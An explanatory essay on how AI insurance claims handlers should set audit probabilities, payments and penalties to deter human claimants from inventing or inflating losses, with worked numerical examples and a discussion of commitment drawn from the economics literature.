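# Designing AI claims handlers for claimants who may lie: audits, commitment and predictability

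## The claims problem, and an example in numbers

In claims handling, an insurer decides what it owes a policyholder who reports a loss. A customer reports that a thief took her bicycle, or that a power cut spoiled the food in her freezer, and asks for money. The insurer can pay, refuse, or spend something on verifying the story first. Retailers face much the same choice when a customer asks for a refund, as do benefits offices when a person applies for support. Human employees called adjusters used to make nearly all of these decisions, but AI claims handlers now make many of them. These deployed AI systems decide, or help decide, whether to pay, verify or refuse.

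The claimant (a person, or software acting for a person) knows whether the loss happened, but the insurer does not. The insurer can find out by checking, but checking costs money. Checking every claim would spend most of that money on honest people, and checking none would let anyone collect by lying. Human adjusters used a mixture of rules, experience and hunches, which made them inconsistent but also hard to predict. A model tends to apply one policy to every claim, and claimants can learn from what it does. The central question for anyone designing such a system is how claimants' behaviour changes when a predictable model replaces human adjusters.

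### What AI systems now do with claims

Lemonade, an American insurer that sells renters, homeowners, pet and car cover through an app, has gone a long way in this direction. Its customers file claims by chatting with a bot called AI Jim. According to the company's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), the bot took the first report of a loss without human help 96% of the time, and the company automated roughly 55% of its claims from start to finish. The bot often pays or declines claims within seconds. It passes claims to human staff if it has no authority to settle them or if they raise a concern. Claimants can support a claim with receipts, notes of where and when they bought the item and sometimes a police report. The company also asks them to record a video explaining what happened.

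A fraud-detection system called Forensic Graph runs behind the bot and looks for links among many small signals in a customer's dealings with the company. Lemonade says the system has helped it avoid millions of dollars in potential losses. That benefit is hard to assess without knowing how many honest claims the system also flagged.

Automation has since gone further. Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q2 2026* (2026) reports higher rates of instant claims in pet and renters insurance. It also reports that claims handling cost 5% of premiums, down from 13% in the third quarter of 2022, and puts the industry average at about 9%. In November, Hemenway (2026) reported in *Insurtech Lemonade Posts $43.7M Loss for Q3* that the company had about 3.5 million customers, 23% more than a year before.

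A low handling cost does not by itself show that the controls work, because an insurer that paid every claim unread would have an even lower one. The gross loss ratio, the share of premiums spent on claims and handling costs, is slightly more reassuring. Lemonade reported that its ratio fell from 67% to 60% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, so any false claims the bot lets through are not yet overwhelming the business. But prices and weather also affect the ratio, so it is weak evidence about fraud.

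The German insurer Allianz fully automates simple claims that arrive in large numbers. *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, a company article from March 2026, describes the process for its German pet insurance. Software reads the uploaded invoice, checks items such as the date and policy number against the policy data, and sends uncertain cases to a human expert. In 2025 the company fully automated 49.7% of these claims and paid simple ones within a few hours. Such checks show that the paperwork matches the policy, but they do less to show that the pet was ill, because a forged invoice, which AI tools have made easy to produce, could carry the right date and number.

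In Australia the same company uses a system called Project Nemo for small food-spoilage claims, which surge when a storm cuts the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, from November 2025, describes seven software agents. A planner starts the work and a cyber agent handles data security. Other agents confirm that the policy covers spoiled food, check that the claim matches a recorded weather event, look for signs of fraud and calculate the payout. An "audit agent" then summarises all this for a human employee. This agent reviews the other agents' work, whereas an audit in the economist's sense is a check on the claimant. The weather check is cheap and rules out claims for storms that never happened, but it can't detect a false claim from someone who did lose power but had an empty freezer.

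Allianz has described the human role in Nemo in two ways. In November 2025 it stressed that a claims professional makes each payout decision and that the company never automates it. In March 2026 it wrote that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, and did not repeat the promise about payments. Perhaps only the wording changed, but the difference matters for fraud. If people review only the claims that the software would reject, rather than every claim, nobody checks a false claim that looks ordinary. Sending rejections to people is worthwhile because it protects honest claimants from wrongful refusal, but it doesn't reduce the insurer's exposure to lies.

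Refunds raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Mastercard offers retailers a service called Return Risk Intelligence, which flags suspicious patterns, such as one card number appearing in dozens of returns to many sellers. The retailer can then hold the refund for a day or two while it verifies the return. One drawback of this verification is that honest customers whose returns are flagged also have to wait.

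### Invented and inflated losses

A misreport is a claim for a loss that did not happen, or for more than the claimant lost. An owner might invent a loss by reporting a bicycle stolen when it was not, or inflate one by claiming 500 for a stolen bicycle that was worth 300.

The insurance industry distinguishes "soft" from "hard" fraud, which only roughly matches the distinction between inflated and invented losses. Viaene and Dedene (2004), in *Insurance Fraud*, explain that "soft" fraud usually means opportunism by normally honest people, above all padding a genuine claim, while "hard" fraud means a planned scam such as a staged accident or a bogus burglary. The industry's terms are partly about character and planning, while "invented" and "inflated" describe only the claim. The neighbour with the empty freezer has invented a loss, but he is not an organised criminal. For designing a claims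 handler, the content of the claim is usually more useful to know, because it determines what a check must find out. If the loss may be invented, the check must establish whether it happened, and if it may be inflated, the check must establish its value, which is open to argument.

Inflated claims may well cost insurers more than invented ones. Viaene and Dedene cite a 2001 survey of American property and casualty insurers (the firms that cover homes, cars and liability) in which respondents with 73% of the market attributed the major losses to soft fraud. The same respondents agreed that it was difficult to judge the extent of either kind.

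In law, fraud generally requires a material misrepresentation, an intent to deceive and the aim of gaining an unauthorised benefit, as Viaene and Dedene set out. A claimant who relies in good faith on a repair shop's mistaken estimate may therefore overstate her loss without committing fraud. An audit may reveal that the figure was wrong without revealing why, so a designer who penalises wrong figures will sometimes punish mistakes.

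### How common fraud is

The most widely quoted figure is that fraud makes up about 10% of claims, or sometimes of claims costs. Feinman (2024), in *Misinformation About Insurance Fraud*, traces it to the late 1980s, when the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, asked claims adjusters for their opinion. They estimated that fraud accounted for about 10% of property and casualty insurers' losses and handling costs. Nobody has explained the survey's method, and Sharon Tennyson, a Cornell University researcher whom Feinman quotes, called the figure "more folk wisdom than fact". Decades after the survey, a 2022 report by the Coalition Against Insurance Fraud still treated 10% as credible. It multiplied that rate by $450.8 billion of loss costs to estimate $45 billion of property and casualty fraud a year, which became part of a headline total of $308.6 billion for all kinds of insurance.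 The calculation assumes that the rate of fraud has not changed in three decades, despite the arrival of the internet and fraud-detection software.

Counting proven cases gives a far lower number. Richard Derrig, a former vice president of research at the Insurance Fraud Bureau of Massachusetts, studied ten years of the bureau's work and found about 25 suspected frauds for each provable one. At that ratio, if 10% of claims were suspect, 0.4% would be provable criminal fraud. In 2022, insurers referred 3,513 cases to the same bureau. It accepted 1,514 for further investigation and sent 160 to prosecutors, or about one referral in twenty.

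Feinman is a critic of the industry, and his preferred numbers need as much care as the ones he attacks. His figure counts only provable crime, so it is a minimum. He grants that some fraud may lack available proof, and a claimant who adds 200 to the price of a stolen bicycle is unlikely to be prosecuted. The 10% figure measures suspicion, and it is not a maximum because adjusters cannot suspect what they do not notice. The actual amount of misreporting could be far from either figure.

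European estimates of insurance fraud are also uncertain. Viaene and Dedene report estimates from the 1990s that put fraud at between 5 and 10% of yearly non-life payments in most European countries, and a trade association's estimate of at least about 2% of premium income. They thought figures of this size were enough to show a sizeable problem, at least if fraud is defined broadly. They also cite an American anti-fraud forum held in 2000, which found the various estimates "confusing and often contradictory". Fraud is hard to measure because it is deliberately hidden, it changes as opportunities change, and people who measure it disagree on what counts.

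Even a good estimate of the fraud rate would be a poor foundation for an AI claims handler, because how much people lie depends partly on how the insurer checks. A rate measured among customers who expected a phone call from an adjuster could rise or fall when the same people deal with a bot that pays in seconds. It is safer to treat the fraud rate as partly a result of the design than as a fixed fact about the population.

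### Private information, audits and promises

Economists have studied this situation for decades, and a few of their terms make it easier to discuss. The claimant's private information is what she knows about the loss that the insurer does not. She can lie because the insurer lacks this information, and the payment gives her a reason to.

A mechanism is the whole set of rules that turns a report into an outcome. The rules cover what evidence a claimant must send, which claims the insurer checks, how much it pays and what happens to a claimant caught lying. Every claims department has a mechanism, even if nobody has written it down. An AI claims handler's mechanism is in its code, its instructions and its thresholds for passing a case to a person.

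People choose what to report with the rules in mind, so a designer has to consider whether they would gain by lying. An incentive constraint requires that telling the truth leave a person at least as well off as lying would. A policyholder with no loss who tells the truth files no claim and receives nothing. The constraint therefore holds for her when a false claim is worth zero or less on average, given the chance of getting away with it and the chance and consequences of being caught. Many people would not lie even when they would gain by it, so the constraint matters for the opportunist, a claimant who misreports whenever the expected gain is positive.

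Some mechanisms try to influence claimants' motives without checking their claims. Lemonade asks each customer to choose a charitable cause and aims to give money to such causes each year. It believes people are less inclined to embellish a claim when a charity they care about might bear the cost, but describes the concept as "new and untested". An insurer that wants a stronger safeguard will usually turn to an audit, which is a costly check that reveals, perfectly or with error, whether a claim is true. It might be a visit to the house or a call to the shop that sold the bicycle.

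Picard (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud*, divides the research into two families of models. In costly state verification, the insurer can learn the truth only by paying for an audit. It may audit by a fixed rule or at random, and may target claims that show signs of fraud. In costly state falsification, the claimant spends resources to make a false claim look true. Verification models isolate the problem of when to audit, and falsification models isolate the problem of what to pay when an audit may not help, though real insurers face both at once.

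Commitment is the insurer's ability to bind itself to an audit policy before claims arrive, and to carry it out even when an audit does not pay for itself. The threat of audits deters people only if they believe it, but once it works, nearly all claims are true and the insurer is tempted to stop paying to check them. Picard treats such limits on credibility as a separate constraint on anti-fraud policy.

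Predictability, which is easy to confuse with commitment, is how well a claimant can tell before filing whether a particular claim would be audited. An insurer could commit to auditing one claim in five, announce this to everybody, and choose the claims at random. It would be fully committed, but no claimant could tell whether hers would be audited. An insurer that audits every claim above 500 and none below it is predictable, and should expect many claims just under that threshold, such as for 490.

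### An insurer with 1,000 policies

A small example with round numbers shows what is at stake. The figures are an illustration and do not describe any actual insurer.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Policies | 1,000 |
| Policyholders with a true loss | 100 |
| Payment for each loss | 1,000 |
| Policyholders without a loss | 900 |
| Opportunists among those without a loss | 45 |
| Cost of one audit | 100 |
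| Finding of an audit | always the truth |
| Payment to a caught liar | nothing |
| Fine on a caught liar, payable to the state | 1,000 |

The example leaves out a lot. All losses are the same size, so nobody can pad a claim, and every misreport is an invented loss. The 100 people with true losses claim exactly what they lost. The other 855 people without a loss stay honest however strong the temptation. Audits make no mistakes, though real investigators do. The fine goes to the state so that the insurer's only gain from catching a liar is the payment it avoids.

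Suppose the insurer never audits and pays whatever claimants ask. An opportunist can collect 1,000 from a false claim at no risk, so all 45 opportunists file one. The insurer receives 145 claims and pays out 145,000, of which 45,000 goes to people who lost nothing. False claims make up 31% of all claims.

That share is well above estimates of real fraud, as expected for an insurer that checks nothing. It is also far larger than the share of dishonest people. Only 5% of policyholders without a loss are opportunists, but the honest 95% file no claims, so a few liars in a large, mostly honest population can account for nearly a third of the claims the insurer receives.

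## Setting payments and audit probabilities when the insurer keeps its word

Suppose the insurer in the example announces that it will audit a certain fraction of claims, chosen at random, and everybody believes it. This section assumes that the insurer keeps its word, even though it may be tempted to skip the audits. It has to decide what fraction to audit and how much to pay.

### The deterrence probability

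Consider an opportunist who has had no loss and is thinking of claiming for one. Write t for the payment, B for the fine and p for the probability of an audit. If no audit takes place he gains t, and if one does he loses B. His expected gain from lying is therefore

(1 − p)t − pB

Lying stops paying when this expression is zero or less. That happens when p is at least

t / (t + B)

This is the deterrence probability, the lowest chance of an audit at which an opportunist gains nothing by lying. In the example t and B are both 1,000, so it is 0.5. At that probability an opportunist is indifferent between lying and staying honest, and we assume for now that he stays honest. The insurer therefore receives only the 100 true claims and audits 50 of them. It spends 5,000 on audits and loses nothing to fraud, compared with the 45,000 it lost to liars when it never audited.

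The formula includes neither the cost of an audit nor the number of opportunists. If better software cut the cost of an audit from 100 to 10, the insurer would still have to audit half its claims to deter lying, but it would spend 500 on audits instead of 5,000.

Auditing more than half of claims would waste money. Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009), in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, explain that an insurer should never audit every claim, because lying would then be a certain loss and the insurer could audit slightly fewer claims without tempting anyone to lie. Auditing less than half is a much worse mistake, because all 45 opportunists file if the audit probability is even just below 0.5. The insurer then audits about half of the 145 claims and pays about half of the false ones, at a total cost of nearly 30,000.

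A real insurer would probably not face such a sharp cliff, which arises because the example's opportunists are all alike. Dionne and colleagues let policyholders differ in the "moral cost" of fraud, or how much committing it bothers them. In their model, fraud declines gradually as the chance of detection rises and disappears at the deterrence probability. An insurer that falls slightly short of that probability would then lose only a little money.

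Deterring everybody is not always the cheapest policy. If the example had 4 opportunists instead of 45, the insurer could pay all their false claims for 4,000, which is less than the 5,000 it would spend on deterrence. *Insurance Claims Fraud* (Müller, Schmeiser and Wagner, 2021) also finds that an insurer trying to minimise its costs may not want to eliminate fraud. But its model takes each portfolio's probability of fraud as given, so it leaves out the possibility that a lenient insurer leads more people to lie. An insurer would also struggle to know that it had only 4 opportunists, because opportunists look like everyone else until lying becomes profitable.

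### Larger fines and nervous liars

A larger fine lets the insurer audit less. The table shows this for the running example, with 100 honest claims of 1,000 and audits that cost 100 each.

| Fine | Deterrence probability | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10,000 |
| 250 | 0.80 | 8,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 5,000 |
| 4,000 | 0.20 | 2,000 |
| 9,000 | 0.10 | 1,000 |

Taken to its extreme, this suggests threatening liars with ruin and hardly auditing at all. The economist Robert Townsend noticed this possibility in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), the paper that founded the study of costly state verification. If the insurer can make the punishment as severe as it likes, it can set the audit probability as close to zero as it likes. The probability cannot be exactly zero, because then no liar would ever be punished.

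There are good reasons not to rely on very large penalties. People cannot pay more than they own, courts will not enforce every penalty an insurer sets, and real audits sometimes condemn an honest claimant. Theorists therefore usually cap penalties. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) describes a three-way trade-off between the maximum penalty, the amount of verification and the bias of the outcome. The paper includes a conjecture that under limited liability, where a cap protects people from large losses, no mechanism beats some mixture of verifying everyone and paying everyone. The top row of the table is a simple case of the same difficulty. Without a fine, a person who invents a loss risks nothing, so only an audit that is certain to happen will stop him.

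Risk aversion helps the insurer. A risk-averse person dislikes a gamble even when its average outcome is zero, because losing 1,000 hurts him more than winning 1,000 pleases him. Dionne and colleagues define the deterrence probability for such people by comparing utilities rather than sums of money. If u(W) is the utility of having wealth W, it is the value of p that solves

(1 − p) u(W + t) + p u(W − B) = u(W)

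If utility is the logarithm of wealth, a common textbook assumption, an audit probability of only 0.45 would deter an opportunist with wealth of 5,000, and 0.37 would deter one with 2,000. A designer should be reluctant to audit less on this basis, because insurers do not know how wealthy or risk-averse their opportunists are. Someone who files many small false claims, perhaps with software, can also rely on gains and losses averaging out, so t/(t + B) is probably about right for him.

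### Fixed rules and random audits

Claims departments usually choose which claims to audit by following rules, such as checking every claim above some limit, rather than at random. The earliest formal work studied such rules.

Townsend considered a policyholder whose loss only he can observe and an insurer who can learn its size only through a costly check, which never errs. They agree in advance which losses to verify and how much money will change hands. If the insurer does not verify, the payment cannot depend on the size of the loss, because the policyholder would always report whichever size paid most. Townsend showed that the best contract of this type verifies every loss above a certain level and pays nothing for losses below it. It therefore has a deductible, the first part of any loss, which the policyholder bears himself. In one example, verification costs a fixed fraction of the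 payment, and as that fraction rises from zero to one, the best contract shrinks from full cover to none.

If a claims bot pays small claims instantly and sends large ones for checking, opportunists will keep their claims just under the limit. Under a fixed rule that kept people honest, the insurer would refuse small claims instead of paying them unchecked. Müller and colleagues warn that auditing only claims above a threshold becomes very ineffective once policyholders, or a third party such as a repair shop, learn about the policy.

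Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, reached a parallel result for loans. Attar and Campioni's review, *Costly State Verification and Debt Contracts*, sets out the assumptions. In the basic version, the borrower and the lender are both risk neutral, meaning that they care only about average amounts. Only the borrower sees how well the project did, the lender commits to the contract in advance, and each report either always triggers an audit or never does. Under these assumptions, the best contract is ordinary debt. The borrower repays a fixed sum or, if he cannot, declares bankruptcy, is audited and hands over whatever is left. Bankruptcy corresponds to an insurance claim, since both are reports of bad news that cost money to check. If the borrower is risk averse, the lender leaves him a constant amount in bankruptcy as a kind of insurance.

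These results assume that the insurer doesn't audit at random, and Townsend himself showed that random audits do better. If the insurer verifies every report of a bad outcome, anyone who falsely reports one will certainly be worse off than if he had told the truth. The insurer can therefore lower the audit probability slightly without making him lie, and save some of the cost. Townsend called this "a major criticism of the deterministic scheme". He also noted that random checks were already common, for instance in the timing of bank audits. In the running example, auditing every claim costs 10,000 and auditing half of them at random costs 5,000, with equally honest claimants.

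The saving is proportionally much larger for small claims. Verifying a claim for 50 costs 100, so no insurer would want to cover such losses if it had to verify every claim. With a fine of 1,000, the deterrence probability for a claim of 50 is 50/1,050, or just under 5%, so random audits would cost the insurer an average of about 5 per claim. An insurer that settles thousands of small claims by software should find this saving more useful than the halving of costs on large ones.

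Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png generalised the case for random audits in 1989. As Attar and Campioni describe the model, a risk-neutral principal (here the insurer) deals with a risk-averse agent (the claimant) and may not leave him with less than nothing. If the best scheme leaves the agent with something in every situation, no report is audited with certainty. The reason is essentially Townsend's: if an audit were certain, the principal could always lower its probability slightly.

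### Paying more after an audit

Mookherjee and Png also found that the insurer should reward claimants when an audit shows their reports to be true, even though those claimants have only done what they were supposed to do. A liar can't collect a reward that depends on passing an audit, so the insurer can move money into that reward to keep it from him.

If the insurer pays 900 for a claim it does not audit and 1,111 for one that an audit confirms, the deterrence probability falls from 0.5 to 900/1,900, or about 0.47, and honest claimants still receive 1,000 on average. Risk-averse claimants will dislike the uncertainty, but when the gap between the two payments is tiny, this dislike is negligible compared with the saving on audits, so in theory the insurer should always offer at least a small reward. In this example, though, the insurer saves only about 260 across 100 claimants, or less than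 3 each, which probably does not justify the trouble of explaining the scheme to customers.

Fagart and Picard (1999), in *Optimal Insurance Under Random Auditing*, worked out what an insurance policy with random audits should cover. The answer depends on how policyholders' attitude to risk changes with wealth. If they dislike a given gamble equally whether rich or poor, the best policy pays nothing for small losses. For larger ones, it pays the loss minus a deductible if the insurer has verified the claim. An unverified claim carries an additional deductible, which disappears as the damage becomes extremely large. This extra deductible serves the same purpose as the reward by making an unverified claim less attractive. If policyholders mind a given gamble less as they get richer, which seems more realistic, the best policy may pay something for small claims, and a larger loss may sometimes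 bring a smaller payment. A policy that paid less for a larger loss would be hard to sell and would give people with larger losses a reason to understate them.

Insurers could also reduce the temptation to lie by paying every claimant less, but this is usually a bad bargain. If the insurer in the example paid 800 for each loss of 1,000, the deterrence probability would fall to 0.44 and the insurer would save about 560 on audits, but honest claimants would lose 20,000 in total.

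Changing payments makes more sense when auditors are scarce. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study a principal who can audit only some of the people asking for a share, and find that the best mechanism combines targeted random audits with distorted allocations. Suppose the insurer in the example could audit only 40 of its 100 claims. It could still deter every opportunist by paying 667 for unaudited claims, and could keep honest claimants' average payment at 1,000 by paying 1,500 when an audit confirms the claim. But two neighbours with identical stolen bicycles could then receive very different payments, so hiring another investigator would usually be better.

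Benefits offices and relief funds sometimes have to divide a fixed sum, and how they divide it affects how many audits they need. *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (2026) compares division in proportion to claims with a rule called constrained equal awards, which gives everyone the same amount except that nobody receives more than she claimed. Suppose two people share 1,000 and one claims all of it. If the other lost 400, claiming 1,000 instead gains her about 214 under proportional division but only 100 under equal awards. The paper proves that, when each claim can be only high or low and audits are perfect, the equal-awards rule minimizes the gain from exaggerating and, with a suitable audit policy, keeps people honest with the fewest expected audits. The result may not hold with many claim sizes or imperfect audits.

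### Auditing large claims more often

So far the insurer has used one audit rate, because every claim was for the same amount. If amounts vary and the fine stays at 1,000, the deterrence probability rises with the size of the claim: 0.17 for a claim of 200, 0.33 for 500, 0.5 for 1,000 and 0.75 for 3,000. A single rate high enough for the largest claims would waste audits on small ones.

In 1987, Kim Border and Joel Sobel studied how to choose payments and audit probabilities jointly when people might understate their wealth, according to *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026). Insurance claimants lie by overstating their losses instead, so an insurer has to worry about high reports rather than low ones. In Mookherjee and Png's results, the audit probability also depends on the report. Their principal never audits the report that brings him the most money, which for an insurer is a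 report of no loss. He audits the others with a probability that falls as the payment to him rises.

Larger claims need more audits because a fixed fine deters less when there is more to gain. If the fine always equaled the amount claimed, the deterrence probability would be 0.5 for every claim.

### Padded claims and forfeiture

Most insurance fraud is probably padding rather than invention, and a claimant who pads a real loss would have been paid something for an honest claim. Suppose she has lost 400 but reports 1,000. She would receive 400 if she were honest, so to deter her, the insurer has to make lying worth no more than 400 to her, rather than no more than zero.

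What happens to the true part of the claim now becomes important. If a lie forfeits the whole claim, a padder who meets an audit receives nothing and pays the fine of 1,000. Lying stops paying when

(1 − p) × 1,000 − p × 1,000 ≤ 400

which requires an audit probability of 0.30. If the insurer still pays the true 400 to a padder it catches, she is only 600 out of pocket after the fine. The condition becomes

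(1 − p) × 1,000 − p × 600 ≤ 400

and the required probability rises to 0.375. With 100 honest claims of 1,000, forfeiture would save the insurer 750 in audits.

Forfeiture is much more useful when the insurer cannot rely on a fine. The table shows the audit probability needed to deter people with different true losses from claiming 1,000.

| True loss | Whole claim forfeited, fine of 1,000 | True part paid, fine of 1,000 | Whole claim forfeited, no fine | True part paid, no fine |
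|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 900 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

In the last column, a padder who gets caught ends up where honesty would have left her, so she risks nothing by padding. An AI claims handler creates this situation when it finds an inflated invoice, quietly corrects the figure and pays the rest. That is good customer service for honest mistakes, but an opportunist would learn to inflate every invoice.

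As the top row shows, if a person with no loss can also claim 1,000, the insurer still needs an audit probability of 0.5, whatever it does about padding. It can use the lower figures only if it can rule out invented losses more cheaply than by a full audit. An inexpensive check that a loss occurred, even one that revealed nothing about its value, could therefore reduce the number of full audits considerably.

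Under the British forfeiture rule in section 12 of the *Insurance Act 2015*, an insurer is not liable to pay a fraudulent claim and may recover anything it has already paid on it. By giving notice, the insurer may also treat the contract as having ended at the time of the fraudulent act and keep the premiums, but it remains liable for earlier losses. According to i-law's legal reference work *Fraudulent Claims*, a policyholder who fraudulently exaggerates a loss forfeits the full claim, including any genuine part. The statute covers contracts formed after 12 August 2016, but judges had developed the rule long before then.

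The *Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* give the example of a policyholder who submits a genuine claim in January and adds a fabricated item in March. The fraudulent act takes place in March, so the insurer may end the contract from that point. The Act does not define fraud, and courts decide what counts as fraud on common-law principles, so an AI system does not establish that a claim is forfeit just by detecting a wrong figure.

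How much forfeiture punishes a claimant depends on the size of his genuine loss. A person who adds 100 to a true loss of 900 stands to lose 900, while one who invents the entire 1,000 has no genuine claim to lose. Forfeiture therefore works best against people with large real losses who are tempted to add a little, and by itself does nothing to deter invented claims. Section 12 does not include a fine either, so the only sanctions of its own that an insurer can use against an invented claim are ending the cover and keeping the premiums. If an opportunist values the rest of his policy at 100 and fears no other consequence, the deterrence probability for an invented claim of 1,000 is 0.91. The running example's figure of 0.5 depends on a fine that many private insurers could not count on.

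In practice, other penalties may fill some of the gap. Müller and colleagues note that in Germany an insurer can charge a detected fraudster for the audit and administration. He may also face court costs and have trouble getting cover from the same insurer again. They think the total penalty could exceed the loss in some cases. A designer should try to estimate this total, as opportunists perceive it, before choosing an audit rate.

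### Many claim sizes, and claimants who pick the worst outcome

When there are many possible losses and claims, the insurer needs an audit probability for each claim size. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) shows how to compute good probabilities. It assumes perfect audits, a very large population of claimants who will all lie if it pays, and a penalty that depends on the amount claimed but not on the true loss. Such a penalty matches a rule under which any lie forfeits the whole claim. The paper's "penalty" includes the return of the payment, so in the running example it would be 2,000 for a claim of 1,000.

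Das and colleagues also assume that once the insurer publishes its list, the claimants settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for it. An equilibrium is a pattern of claims in which nobody would gain by changing only her own claim. We assumed earlier that an opportunist who faces an audit probability of exactly 0.5 stays honest. If the claimants settle on the worst equilibrium instead, all 45 opportunists lie, and the insurer loses nearly 30,000. It can avoid this by auditing 51% of claims, at a cost of 5,100. Auditing 50.1% would be slightly better, and 50.01% better still, as long as the probability stays above 50%. Das and colleagues prove that for this reason an exact optimum may not exist, so their algorithm looks for a list that is as close to optimal as the user wants. In practice an insurer should add a margin to the deterrence probability, and probably a bigger one than the mathematics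 requires.

Their method rests on a simple observation. A false claim for a given amount is worth the same to everybody who might make it, so all the liars will choose whichever false claim is worth most. Call its value u. People whose true loss would bring them less than u will lie, and people whose true loss would bring them more will be honest. To hold the value of a false claim down to u, the insurer must audit it with probability

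(payment − u) / penalty

For a payment of 1,000, a penalty of 2,000 and a u of 400, this gives 0.30, the same as for the padder above. Auditing one claim size more often than this formula requires is wasteful, because liars will just claim a different amount. If the insurer audits that size less often, liars will prefer it.

Suppose claims can be for 200, 600 or 1,000, the fine is 1,000, and the insurer has already ruled out invented losses. To keep everybody honest, the insurer must keep u at 200 by auditing no claims for 200, a quarter of those for 600 and 40% of those for 1,000. If 4 claimants have true losses of 200, 36 have losses of 600 and 60 have losses of 1,000, the audits cost 3,300. The insurer could instead let the 4 people with small losses lie. It would raise u to 600, stop auditing claims for 600 and audit just over a fifth of those for 1,000. The 4 would all claim 600 and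 collect 1,600 too much between them, but the audits would cost only about 1,200. The total would be about 2,800, which is less than the cost of keeping everybody honest. If 10 people had losses of 200 and 30 had losses of 600, keeping everybody honest would be cheaper.

There are infinitely many possible lists of probabilities, but Das and colleagues show that the insurer only needs to consider values of u just above or just below one of the honest payments. Between two neighbouring payments, the insurer's result changes along a straight line, so the best point is at one end. For each of these values, they also consider which false claim to leave most attractive to liars. The number of candidates is roughly the square of the number of claim sizes, so 100 sizes would give about 10,000, which a computer can search almost instantly. The candidates do not depend on how common each size of loss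 is, so an insurer that does not know these frequencies can try the candidates out over many rounds, and its average shortfall compared with the best fixed list shrinks towards zero.

In the simulations, dividing claims into more size bands improved results quickly at first and then made little difference, so a designer probably does not need a separate audit rate for every amount. When penalties were larger, the insurer audited less, as the deterrence formula would suggest. An insurer that maximised its own result audited more than one that maximised its and the claimants' combined welfare, because a payment to a liar is a loss to the insurer but only a transfer for society, whereas an audit uses up real resources. A benefits office might therefore reasonably tolerate more misreporting than a private insurer.

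An AI claims handler could easily adjust its audit rates after seeing each week's claims, but Das and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this adds nothing. One claimant in a large population cannot change the overall pattern of claims, so she cares only about the audit probabilities she ends up facing. Any behaviour that a reactive policy could produce is therefore also possible under some fixed list. A reactive insurer can also remove bad equilibria by threatening to audit everybody if the pattern of claims departs from the one it wants. A slight adjustment to a fixed list removes them just as well, provided that penalties do not rise faster than payments in percentage terms. Losing the payment plus a flat fine satisfies this condition, and so does a penalty of ten times the payment. The proof does not cover fines that rise steeply with the size of the claim.

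The result also assumes that the insurer can buy as many audits as it needs. If the number of audits is fixed, the audit probability falls as more people file. Suppose the example's insurer employs enough investigators for 50 audits. If only the 100 honest claimants file, the audit probability is 0.5 and lying does not pay. If all 45 opportunists file as well, it drops to 50/145, or 0.34, and lying pays for all of them. Das and colleagues give a formula for the capacity that removes this danger, which comes to 72.5 audits in the example. The insurer would therefore need capacity for 73 audits to deter the opportunists, even though it would carry out only about 50 once they were deterred.

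## Making the promise to audit credible

The previous section assumed that the insurer audits as often as it says it will. In the running example, those audits deter every opportunist, so each one only confirms that a claimant told the truth. A manager will soon ask why the company pays for checks that never find anything. The claims have already been filed, so skipping the audits would save 5,000 without letting any false claims through.

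Opportunists can foresee this, and if they expect the insurer to skip its audits, they will lie whatever it has announced. *The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) calls such announcements "empty threats". It models a tax authority that decides whether to audit only after it has received the tax returns, and a claims department likewise decides after it has received the claim.

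### The equilibrium without commitment

An insurer that has not bound itself audits a claim only if it expects the audit to pay for itself. The audit costs c, and it saves the payment t if the claim is false. It brings in nothing else, because the fine goes to the state. If a share m of all claims is false, an audit saves m × t on average, so it is worth its cost when m is above

c / t

In the running example this is 100/1,000, or 10%.

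If all 45 opportunists lie, 31% of claims are false and an average audit saves 310, so the insurer will want to audit every claim. But if it does, the opportunists will all stay honest, the insurer will stop auditing, and the opportunists will all want to lie again. The only stable outcome is in between, where each side plays a mixed strategy, choosing at random with set probabilities so that the other side cannot foresee the choice.

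The opportunists file just enough false claims to make up 10% of the total. With 100 true claims, that means about 11.1 false ones, so each opportunist lies about one time in four. The insurer audits half of all claims, because every opportunist would lie if it audited fewer and none would if it audited more. *The Impact of Insurance Fraud Detection Systems* (Schiller, 2003) sets out the same equilibrium for risk-averse policyholders. Risk aversion lowers the audit rate, but the false share of claims is still c/t.

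The insurer audits about 56 of its 111 claims, which costs 5,556. It also pays the 5.6 false claims that it does not audit, which costs another 5,556. The total of 11,111 is more than twice the 5,000 that an insurer with commitment would spend. Most of the extra money goes to the state, because the opportunists' fines cancel out their winnings on average.

Honest policyholders bear this cost through their premiums. Picard (1996), in *Auditing claims in the insurance market with fraud*, finds that their loss can be so large that the insurance market shuts down completely. The example is much milder, at about 11 per policy instead of 5. (Its false share of 10% matches the industry's much-repeated estimate of fraud, but only because the example uses round numbers.)

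This equilibrium is a reasonable baseline for a department of human adjusters. A busy adjuster will decide whether each claim is worth the trouble of checking. Many managers will also track the hit rate, the share of audited claims that turn out to be false, and cut audits when it drops too low to justify their cost. The baseline may overstate the problem, since adjusters who hate being cheated will do some audits that cost more than they save, which gives the insurer partial commitment.

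### Larger fines and cheaper audits

A larger fine saves the insurer money if it can commit to an audit rate, but without commitment the insurer in the example gains nothing. If the fine rises from 1,000 to 3,000, the deterrence probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but audits are still worth their cost only if at least 10% of claims are false, so about 11.1 false claims still arrive. The insurer saves 2,778 by halving its audits but pays 2,778 more to liars it no longer catches, so its total cost stays at 11,111.

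Cheaper audits produce the opposite pattern, with fewer false claims but the same audit rate. If an audit costs 10 instead of 100, the insurer is willing to audit once 1% of claims are false, so only about one false claim arrives. The audit rate stays at half, as it would with commitment. In this equilibrium, the insurer's payoffs determine how often opportunists lie, while the audit rate depends on the opportunists' payoffs.

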